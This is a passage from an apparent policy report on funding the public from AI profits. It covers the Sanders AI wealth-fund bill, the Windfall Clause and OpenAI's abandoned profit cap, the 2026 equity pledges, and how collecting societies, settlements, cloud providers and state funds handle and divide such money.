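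Valuation also affects how much the fund spends, because the bill sets the payout at 5 percent of market value. For unlisted companies, the bill uses the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method. An inflated price in a small private sale could therefore raise the payout by billions that the company never earned.

A mixed company that separates its AI business could also shift value out of it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) expresses doubt that a large, integrated technology company can separate AI from the rest of its business, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. Google, for example, uses its models in search, email and advertising. If the new AI company agreed to pay its former parent an extra $5 billion a year for data and the use of the brand, and investors valued it at 20 times its earnings, its value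 would fall by $100 billion and the public's half by $50 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz recognise that separate AI companies carry this risk because no outside shareholders would be there to object.

Most pension savers would come out ahead if the fund distributed its returns equally, though Axios also asks whether diluting their holdings takes money from the people the bill is supposed to help. A $7 trillion fund amounts to about $20,600 for each American, so anyone with less than about $41,000 in the affected companies would gain more than the half they lost. Share ownership is so concentrated that the large majority of people hold less than that.

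### Control

Critics worry most about a government that regulates a company and also owns half of it. The Cato Institute (2026) compares such a government to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. The government buys from these companies, investigates them and can sue them, and as a shareholder it would lose money by doing these jobs well. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Columbia Gorge News, wants to tax AI companies directly and build a separate public AI service. He expects that if the government took shares, the industry's present owners would stay in control and the government would have a conflict of interest.

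American Action Forum is more concerned about competition. The fund would have representatives on the boards of rival developers, all with the same official goals, and federal law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. The bill prohibits the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but that would be difficult to enforce. The same representatives could vote against price cuts at two companies because the cuts would lose both companies money, without any coordination.

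R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* warns that lenders might expect the state to rescue companies it partly owns, and so watch those companies' risks less closely. The bill forbids using the fund for rescues, but Congress could still pay for one from the ordinary budget, as it did for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

Avi-Yonah, by contrast, thinks the main reason for public ownership is regulation, and that the limited voting rights in the professors' proposal would be too weak for it. He would prefer a golden share, which lets a government veto a company's major decisions. He also doubts that the stake would produce much revenue, because AI companies rarely pay dividends. To raise money, the state would have to sell shares and lose influence, or use its influence to force dividends.

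Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) answer the political objection in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* by comparing their tax with the versions of a public stake that OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Trump have been offering. They expect private deals with individual companies to produce shares without votes, on terms that a later administration could cancel. A law would at least apply the same rule to every company and make the fund publish how it votes.

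A comment in GeekWire suggests that the state collect dividends for ten or fifteen years and sell its shares on a published schedule. But a developer that spends heavily on growth may pay no dividends in that period, in which case nearly all the revenue would come from the sale. Once it sold the shares, the state would also no longer share in the developer's losses, so investors would have to guess what tax would come next.

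Non-voting shares would address most of the objections about control, and the fund would still share in profits and losses just as it would with voting shares. Sanders would probably reject them. He told reporters that the public should be able to stop AI developments that would harm people, and the fund needs votes to do that.

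## The Windfall Clause and other voluntary pledges

The best-known voluntary pledge is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a level that almost no company has reached. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned it into a detailed plan in *The Windfall Clause*, written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI provided some of their funding.

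### The schedule

A company that signs the clause promises to pay a distributor, an organisation that spends the money for the public good. Each year the company compares its profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profit, with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. The illustrative 2020 schedule works like income tax brackets. The middle column assumes world output of $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

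| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Owed on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $500 billion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 percent of the other $380 billion, which is $3.8 billion. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, its tax would be $105 billion.

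| Annual profit | Owed under the clause | Share of profit | 21% corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 | $21 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% | $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% | $420 billion |
| $5 trillion | $771 billion | 15.4% | $1,050 billion |
| $15 trillion | $3,671 billion | 24.5% | $3,150 billion |

The clause takes more than the corporate tax only when one company earns over $13 trillion a year, about 11 percent of world output.

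The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose. A company that has paid 1 percent for several years can hardly claim, when it owes 20 percent, that it never meant its promise to be binding. The payments also let the distributor practice with modest sums. O'Keefe and colleagues tied the thresholds to world output because a profit that looks like a windfall today might look ordinary in a much larger economy.

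When "The Windfall Clause" was written, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the second bracket. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of world output. NVIDIA has since reached the second bracket. At the rate of its latest quarter, it would earn about $310 billion a year in operating income and owe $1.9 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing because it has an operating loss.

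The clause is best understood as insurance against a single company capturing a large part of the world economy. If one developer earned $11 trillion a year, it would owe about $2 trillion. Ten developers earning $1.1 trillion each would make the same total profit but owe only $98 billion between them. A government that wants money for workers who lose their jobs in the next few years would get nothing from it. The clause also leaves decisions about AI with the company's owners. O'Keefe and colleagues concede both limits and present the clause as an addition to taxation. They would let a company ask an independent body to replace its obligation with a well-designed global tax.

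### Why US law would probably allow it

Directors of an American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so a promise to give away trillions of dollars looks like a breach of duty. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts let directors donate to charity if the gift is reasonable in size and plausibly helps the company, for example by building goodwill. To judge what is reasonable, the courts look at the tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of their taxable income, and the clause's highest payments would far exceed that limit.

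O’Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion a year if it succeeded. After discounting for the long wait and multiplying by 1 percent, they get a present cost of about $650 million. The largest American corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same prices. (They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method for a 10 percent cost of capital, gives about $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.)

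"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" compares the clause to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year in which investors valued the company at $100 million, and he made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013. The options were reasonable pay when the board granted them, though a salary of that size would have been absurd for the head of a small start-up.

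The legal argument is strongest for a company that will probably never have to pay. If a developer signed today with a 10 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2036 onwards, its promise would have a present cost of about $72 billion at the same 10 percent cost of capital. Its directors would need to show a very large benefit in return. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive for this reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than ordinary companies, though, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

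A shareholder who wanted to stop the clause would have to challenge it early, while it still seemed to cost the company almost nothing. Delaware normally allows about three years from the signing for such a claim, and its courts have held that carrying out an old contract does not restart that period. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent third party, in this case the distributor.

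### Why a company would sign

One reason for a company to sign such a pledge is that a reputation for public spirit may make hiring easier. AI researchers are scarce, and some have protested against their employers' projects. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. A promise that might cost nothing for decades would surely have a much smaller effect.

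Political risk gives companies a better reason to sign. If one company became enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, governments might tax it heavily or nationalise it. A company that had already promised to share could hope for milder treatment, and foreign governments whose citizens expected payments would have a reason to object if its home country seized it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Union Minière, a Belgian company that profited hugely from Congolese uranium during the Second World War. Fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the company's profits.

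A company gets the benefits of signing soon afterwards and pays much later, if ever. That makes signing attractive, but once the company has had the benefits, it gains by escaping the cost. The promise also appeals most to companies that don't expect a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that willingness to sign is, if anything, evidence that a company doesn't expect enormous profits soon.

### Whether the promise would hold

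The distributor could sue, because it is a party to the contract. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return, though California and New York require that someone has relied on the promise, for instance by setting up the distributor. Ordinary citizens usually couldn't sue. If the company had founded the distributor and chosen its board, the only organisation with a clear right to sue might not want to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees.

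Developers could not easily reduce their obligation under the clause by moving profit to an affiliate, which works well against national taxes. The clause can cover the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it books them. Splitting the company would be more effective. If the developer that earned $11 trillion divided into ten independent companies with the same shareholders, their combined obligation would fall by 95 percent, unless the clause bound all the successors and added up their profits.

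A company could also sell its technology to one that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would save money, because the sale price counts as profit. They are right about a company whose windfall has already arrived, but selling earlier could save money. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year indefinitely and otherwise earns nothing. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the business is worth about $1 trillion today, and the clause is expected to cost its owners $85 billion. If they sold the technology now for $1 trillion, the company would owe only $8.8 billion.

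A developer could also avoid paying under the clause by spending all its income on the next model, which would leave it with no profit to report. Basing the clause on market value would make this harder, but the developer might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

The company and the distributor can change the contract whenever both agree. A distributor with no money and a claim that may in theory be worth $72 billion might well accept $5 billion now to cancel the claim. If the company went bankrupt, a court would have to value the distributor's uncertain claim, probably at a low figure, and the company's models could then earn a windfall for new owners who owe nothing. After a takeover, the company would still be bound by the contract, but the new owner could move the models and staff into its own business unless the clause also covered future parent companies.

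A company with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might defeat any lawsuit or put pressure on judges and lawmakers, and that a contract cannot fully prevent this.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI (2019) came closer to such a clause than any other leading developer has when it created a company under its original nonprofit to raise money. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could bring in at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors, and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

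OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach 619 times after ten years.

In May 2025 OpenAI decided to abandon the cap. In a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025), Sam Altman wrote that the structure had made sense when a single company might dominate the most advanced AI, but no longer did in a world with many strong competitors. His explanation is somewhat persuasive, because even if competition keeps profits too low for the cap to take effect, investors who can choose between developers will pay less for capped shares. A company that signed the Windfall Clause while its rivals did not would also find it harder to raise money, which affects how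 much developers spend on safety.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake in the company, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The Foundation still appoints the company's board.

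Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive from everything the company ever paid out.

| Total payouts | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
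| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The old structure gave the nonprofit nothing in ordinary outcomes and almost everything in extreme ones, while the new one gives it something in every outcome. Leaving the warrant aside, if only the first and last outcomes were possible, the cap would have been worth more to the nonprofit than the new structure whenever the chance of the $10 trillion outcome was above 2 percent. But if all the caps had risen by the reported 20 percent a year for a decade, they would have totaled $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit's share of $10 trillion would have dropped from $9 trillion to $3.8 trillion.

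The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion and received a quarter of the company in exchange. In OpenAI's view, the nonprofit now has large resources before the most advanced AI arrives, instead of a claim on profits that might follow. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over how likely the extreme outcomes are that were the reason for the cap.

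The change also shows who can enforce a promise like this. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman for abandoning the original mission and lost (Grinstein 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The attorneys general of Delaware and California had much more influence, though they did not save the cap. They negotiated with the company for nearly a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that their agreements included safety commitments, but doubts how fair the deal was.

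The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. That total consists of $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of its assets are therefore a stake in one unlisted company. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the past eight months it has approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million of that, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The approved grants equal about 0.6 percent of its assets and are far below the $25 billion it has pledged to spend on curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks.

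### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their own holdings, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company's stock-market debut in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, which would make the fund's shares worth $75 billion and the founders' pledge $112 billion.

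The dollar value of these pledges can change quickly. Prior (2026), in *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit*, valued the 5 percent pledge at roughly $100 billion in October, when a $2.2 trillion valuation was rumoured. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated that the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price before the listing.

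Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Founders who changed their minds could keep their shares, and nobody would have a contract to enforce. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half of their wealth to charity, is non-binding in the same way. Anthropic also matches employees' donations by up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its third-quarter accounts already include the charge for a donation-matching programme. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

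Google's older pledge suggests that companies sometimes keep such promises. Before its 2004 listing, Google announced that it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charity, and it followed through the next year. But that was a much smaller share of the company than the 5 percent of stock that Anthropic plans to give.

OpenAI has proposed giving shares to the public through the government. In an April 2026 policy paper, it called for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. By July, Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake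 To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and reports that talks with the White House had lasted more than a year. *OpenAI拟捐5%股权给美国主权财富基金* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that the talks were still preliminary and that the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

A 5 percent stake is a modest share of the gains. It entitles the fund to 5 percent of after-tax profit, which is like raising the company's corporate tax rate from 21 to about 25 percent. The companies would also choose the size of the gift. 中财网 describes the offer as partly a way to ease political pressure, and O’Keefe and colleagues listed the same benefit for companies in 2020. If the gift persuaded Congress to drop a larger tax, the public would end up with less.

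### Acting before governments and across borders

The main argument for voluntary pledges is that they can take effect before a tax does. Congress has not passed any of the AI taxes that its members proposed in 2026, and an EU tax would need the consent of 27 governments, while the OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a company with trillions of dollars could afford to lobby against any new tax, so it is better to get its agreement before it becomes rich. This is a good argument for contracts and for shares that a charity already holds, but a weak one for pledges that the giver can revoke.

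No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause since 2020. Economists still discuss the idea, and Korinek and Lockwood assess it alongside compute taxes and public wealth funds, but the companies have moved to gifts of equity. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a version of the clause paid in shares. Shares given today avoid several weaknesses of the original clause, because they have value immediately and their holder doesn't need to measure the company's profit. They also cost the company something immediately, which may explain why the offers are closer to 5 percent than to the clause's top rate of 50 percent.

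Pledged money can also go anywhere in the world, while national tax revenue rarely goes abroad. The countries that host the richest AI companies are mostly wealthy, so taxes on those companies would mainly help people in wealthy countries. OpenAI's proposed fund would lack this advantage because it would belong to the United States, while Anthropic's founders and employees can support causes abroad. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

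The size of each payment depends heavily on who receives the money. Under the 2020 schedule, a company earning $2 trillion would owe $171 billion, or about $21 for each person in the world. If the same money went only to Americans, each would receive about $500.

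## Who handles the money, and what they keep

Money from an AI levy or pledge has to go through an intermediary, such as a collecting society, tax authority, cloud provider or foundation, before it reaches writers, workers or citizens. The intermediary has costs to cover and usually has some say over who gets the rest.

### A euro for a writer

VG Wort collects copyright money for writers, journalists and publishers in Germany, and a German AI levy on text would probably go through it. It took in €150.6 million in 2025, about half of it from charges on phones, printers and other devices, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. The table shows where an average euro of that income went, based on the accounts in its *Transparenzbericht 2025*.

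| | Cents |
|---|---|
| Income from users of copyright | 100.0 |
| Staff, software and other running costs | −9.6 |
| Interest and fees for services | +4.6 |
| Authors' pension and hardship funds | −2.4 |
| Left for authors and publishers | 92.6 |

The society earns interest on the money while it holds it. In 2025 this interest came to €4.5 million and paid for almost a third of the society's running costs. The German societies collect most device charges through a joint agency led by the music society GEMA, so the euro has often passed through another organisation first. The 9.6 cents may therefore not be the whole cost of collection.

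GEMA's own costs were 14.1 percent of its income in 2025, down from 14.9 percent a year earlier (GEMA's *Geschäftsbericht 2025 Infoblatt*). That rate mostly reflects concerts, broadcasting and streaming, since private copying brought in only €50.6 million of its €1.34 billion income (GEMA's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*). Britain's digital services tax is much cheaper to run, but the tax authority collects it from 32 payers and passes it all to the Treasury. VG Wort, by contrast, paid 142,539 recipients in 2025, roughly €1,000 each on average.

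At the end of that year VG Wort still held €215.7 million that it had not distributed, about 17 months of income. Much of this is routine, because the society pays out one year's income during the next, and EU law gives societies nine months after the end of the financial year to distribute it. Disputed payments take far longer. In late 2020 VG Wort took the federal and state governments to arbitration over payment for texts that German universities put online for their students. The two sides reached a deal in early 2026 that covers use since 2017. The deal still needs the finance ministers' consent, and VG Wort expects the first money in 2027, ten years after the earliest use it covers.

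VG Wort has received nothing so far from YouTube and similar platforms under a 2021 German law, because the claims are still in arbitration and the courts. AI developers would have just as much reason to contest a tariff. The society's income from text and data mining, the category closest to AI training, was €440,000 in 2024 and zero in 2025.

Some of what a society withholds goes to other authors. VG Wort's statutes give its authors' pension foundation between 35 and 50 percent of the royalties that libraries pay, after a deduction for costs. In 2025 the foundation received the minimum. French law requires societies to spend a quarter of the private-copying levy on cultural projects. It is now in doubt whether a society may spend money this way without a clear legal basis. In 2019 an academic author sued VG Wort over its payments to the editors of collected volumes and over its science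 fund, which subsidised the printing of scholarly books. A Munich appeal court found both unlawful in 2023. The following year Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether societies may fund culture in this way.

VG Wort has suspended both kinds of payment in the meantime. The same Munich ruling forced the visual artists' society to reorganise its social and cultural funds (VG Bild-Kunst's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*). Senftleben's and Mistral's proposals to put AI levies into cultural funds would therefore need a law that expressly allows it.

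### The publishers' share

Authors and publishers have fought for years over how to divide levies. Belgium used to split its levy on copiers and printers equally between them. Hewlett-Packard, which owed the levy on its printers, challenged the scheme, run by the society Reprobel. In November 2015 the EU Court of Justice ruled against the publishers' half. The levy compensates holders of the reproduction right, and the EU directive did not list publishers among them. Belgium could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation unless it required them to let authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

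VG Wort had long paid publishers a fixed share too, up to half. Martin Vogel, a legal author, sued, and in April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the society could pay only those whose rights it held. Publishers had to return several years of payments, which some small ones said they could not afford. For the next five years they received a share only if the author agreed.

Publishers then turned to legislators. The EU's 2019 copyright directive let countries give publishers a share again, and Germany did so in 2021, but it normally guarantees authors at least two thirds. Authors ended up with a larger share than before the lawsuits, but a smaller one than the courts had given them. An AI levy that did not specify the split would lead to the same dispute between authors and publishers.

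### Anthropic's book settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with American authors had to be divided quickly. Nobody could review every contract, so the negotiators proposed an optional 50-50 split between author and publisher for novels, general non-fiction and university-press books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Textbooks and other educational works got no default, so their split depends on the contract.

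The list of eligible books had 482,460 titles, and claimants had filed claims for 440,490 of them by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The court awarded the lawyers $101.56 million. They also asked for about $21 million for expenses, most of it for the company administering the claims. If the court approves the full amount, the average payment per claimed book will be about $3,130.

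| Recipient | Share of each settlement dollar | Per claimed book |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | 6.8 cents | $231 |
| Expenses and administration | 1.4 cents | $48 |
| Author with the 50-50 split | 45.9 cents | $1,563 |
| Textbook author whose publisher takes 85% | 13.8 cents | $469 |
| Textbook author whose publisher takes 95% | 4.6 cents | $156 |

The last two rows use the shares that many textbook publishers have claimed, according to a letter to the court by Kim Pawlak, who heads the Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA). *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports on the letter. Pawlak estimates that educational authors make up about a quarter of the class. She also says that in some cases publishers claimed most of the money for out-of-print books whose rights may have returned to the author.

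Publishers that claim 85 to 95 percent of settlement money can argue that they are applying the contract, since textbook authors often receive a royalty of 10 to 15 percent. But a royalty is a share of sales, and the publisher pays its costs out of the rest. Suppose a textbook earns the publisher $100, of which it pays the author $15 and spends $65 on editing, printing and marketing. The publisher keeps $20, so the author has 43 percent of the $35 left after costs. Settlement money involves no printing or marketing, so a 15 percent share of it gives the author a much smaller part of the gain than the contract did.

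An author who disagrees must first negotiate with the publisher. If that fails, a special master (a court-appointed official for such disputes) makes a decision that can't be appealed. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed 13 November 2026 as the date claimants could expect details of the first payments, and 20 November as the deadline to object. The administrator removes disputed books from the first distribution, which pays about 70 percent of each award, so objecting delays the author's own money but matters little to a publisher with thousands of undisputed titles.

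### Small losses and large gains

If a fair split gave a textbook's author 40 percent of the $3,130 but the publisher claimed 90 percent, the author would lose about $940. The lawyers who won the settlement charge at least $550 an hour, so $940 would pay for less than two hours of one lawyer's time, and Pawlak writes that these contracts often run to more than 20 pages. A publisher that did the same with 5,000 titles would gain about $4.7 million, enough to pay for a legal department.

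The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965. If each of *N* people loses an amount *s*, and it costs each of them *c* to find out and complain, nobody complains as long as *s* is smaller than *c*. The organisation that divides the money gains *N* × *s*, which can be a large sum. If VG Wort charged every recipient an unjustified €10, it would gain €1.4 million, and no single writer would have a financial reason to sue. (Its members can vote on its rules, but only 1,429 of the 367,745 authors and publishers registered with it were members in December 2025. The rest can only elect delegates.)

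An AI levy would probably spread its money more thinly than either of these examples. The 1.5 percent levy on Anthropic's European sales, estimated earlier at $125 million for nine months, would come to about 28 cents for each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, which would give any one person little reason to check how the money was spent.

By sharing the cost, organised groups can bring complaints that individual authors could not afford. According to TAA (2026), the academic publisher Sage emailed its authors about what share of the settlement to claim and suggested that claiming a different share would cause undue delay. The association filed a motion in court, and Sage agreed to send a correction. The settlement administrator also promised to tell authors who had already filed that they could revise their claims (Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors*).

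### Cloud providers as tax collectors

A token tax could give the companies that host AI models a similar advantage over the government. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers keep the records, check them and enforce the tax on the developers that rent their machines. The same rules would apply when the provider and the developer are the same company, so Google, which runs one of the largest clouds and sells its own models, would audit itself. Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI services, and each owns a stake in a leading developer.

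Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of tokens a year in a country with a 10 percent token tax. If its cloud provider overlooks a fifth of the sales, the developer saves $200 million. The provider loses nothing and keeps a customer that spends billions on its machines. If the provider also owns 15 percent of the developer, its share of the saving is roughly $30 million before other taxes.

The provider has the opposite incentive toward a rival in which it has no stake. Under the proposal, it decides when a developer has failed the outside check, which can lead to a higher tax bill or an outside audit of the developer's model. It would also hold detailed records of the rival's sales growth. Irwin and colleagues want providers to collect this data without invading privacy, but this safeguard mainly protects users and doesn't stop the provider's sales team from learning about a competitor.

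Governments already require some companies to collect tax on their competitors' sales. Since 2021, EU law has made online marketplaces such as Amazon, which also sells its own goods, responsible for VAT on many sales by outside merchants. Most American states have similar rules for sales tax. This works fairly well because the tax is a percentage of a price that the buyer, the merchant and the marketplace can all see, and the marketplace is liable for any tax it fails to collect.

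A token tax based on the customer's bill could work the same way. The conflict is more serious when the provider has to judge something that others can't see, such as how many tokens a model used while reasoning. The government could require the provider to hand over its records and have someone else make the judgement. Virginia does something close to this with its data-centre tax, where a power company reads the meter and a public commission collects the money. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes this separation for a British copyright levy on AI, with one body distributing the money and another checking what developers declare.

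### Money that goes to a government

Digital services tax revenue is hard to trace once it reaches the treasury, because it mixes with all other tax revenue. A law can reserve the money for a purpose, but governments can get around that. If a ministry spends €100 million a year on journalism and a new levy adds €60 million, the ministry can cut its existing funding by €60 million. Journalists then gain nothing, even though the ministry spends the whole levy on journalism.

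American states have received money from tobacco companies every year since a 1998 settlement over the costs of smoking. They could spend it as they chose, and they use less than 3 percent of their settlement and tobacco tax income to prevent smoking. Congressman Casar's token tax bill reserves its money for jobs, but some of the states, cities and non-profits that received grants would pass the money on to other organisations. If it went through three organisations and each kept 10 percent for administration, 73 cents of each dollar would reach the project.

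### Who appoints the trustees

A donor can keep influence over a gift by choosing the people who spend it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, but when the 2025 restructuring took effect, Bret Taylor chaired both boards and Sam Altman sat on both. No outside group elects the Foundation's directors. State attorneys general supervise it, but they normally intervene only if directors break the law or their agreements.

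The Foundation holds almost all its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a grant to a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws could make the Foundation poorer, even if OpenAI never asked it to refuse. The Foundation's directors also decide how quickly it gives money away. US law requires private foundations, but not public charities, to spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. With $167 billion in assets, the Foundation would have to spend more than $8 billion a year under that rule. It gave away $41 million in 2025.

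Politicians could control the money instead of trustees chosen by the donor. Under Sanders's bill, the president would appoint all seven commissioners of the public fund, so one election could decide how the fund votes its shares in the country's leading AI companies. Norway divides power over its oil fund more widely. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, the central bank manages the money and parliament approves the main decisions. Public ownership still creates conflicts. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for excluding companies after the finance minister warned that they might force it to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

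A third option is to let the recipients choose who runs the fund. Javanshir and colleagues would run their levy through a trust whose trustees have a legal duty to creators. They would reserve seats for small creators, make trustees declare conflicts of interest and give both creators and developers a right of appeal. This would limit donors' control but wouldn't remove the problem Olson described, because large publishers and record companies have far more reason than a part-time illustrator to organise for elections.

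### Cash in Alaska, services in Norway

Alaska and Norway each save oil money in a public fund and withdraw part of the fund's value every year. Alaska pays some of the withdrawal to residents as equal cash dividends, and Norway puts all of it into the state budget.

| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund, 2025 | More than $80 billion | About 21 trillion kroner ($2.1 trillion) |
| Planned annual withdrawal | About $3.8 billion (year to June 2026) | About 580 billion kroner (2026) |
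| Withdrawal per inhabitant | About $5,100 | About 103,000 kroner ($10,000) |
| Paid out in cash | $1,000 per eligible resident in 2025 | Nothing |

Alaska has cut its dividend heavily, even though a dividend seems much easier to defend than a line in the budget because every household notices when it shrinks. The formula in a 1982 state law would have paid roughly $3,800 in 2025. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature may set the amount each year regardless of the formula. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but lets the legislature decide how to use its earnings. Dividends now receive less than a fifth of the annual withdrawal from the fund.

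The rest pays for schools, police and other services in a state with no income tax. Residents still benefit, but the cut takes the same amount from a surgeon as from a fish-processing worker, while an income tax would take more from the surgeon.

Norwegians have no individual claim on the fund that a government could cut, and they cannot tell how much of a hospital visit it paid for. A spending rule protects the money instead. It lets the government withdraw, over time, about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which is the fund's expected real return. The government withdrew more during the pandemic but later returned to the rule, and the 2026 budget planned to use 2.8 percent. The rule is not in the constitution and has lasted because the main parties support it. A new AI fund in a more divided country could not count on such support.

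### Safeguards that have been tried

A claim that authors cannot sign away protects them when they negotiate with a stronger partner, but its value depends on what it entitles them to share. German law gives journalists at least a third of what press publishers earn from their special right against search engines and other online services. The collecting society VG Wort makes the claim, so a freelancer doesn't have to sue a publisher she hopes to work for again. It received €4.8 million in 2024, including money for earlier years, and €1.6 million in 2025. Publishers evidently declared little such income. If an AI developer paid a newspaper mostly in free software or for technical cooperation, a claim to a share of licence fees might not cover that payment.

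The copyright scholar Christophe Geiger, writing for CEPA, warns that many early licences between AI companies and publishers were signed without authors' consent. He proposes a legal right to remuneration, with an independent authority to check that money reaches creators. Germany's patent office already supervises collecting societies, and is reviewing how several of them divide the money from cable retransmission. The societies have held back part of that income until they settle the matter, so supervision can also delay payment.

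Caps on deductions have mattered less than one might expect. VG Wort may give its hardship fund up to 10 percent of its income, but in 2025 it gave 0.5 percent. The lawyers in the Anthropic case had agreed to take at most 25 percent of the settlement. They first asked for 20 percent, then 12.5 percent, and received 6.8 percent because the judge compared the fee with the hours they had worked. The award was $198 million less than their first request, or about $450 for each claimed book. The court will also hold back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for the distribution, which gives them a reason to complete it, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

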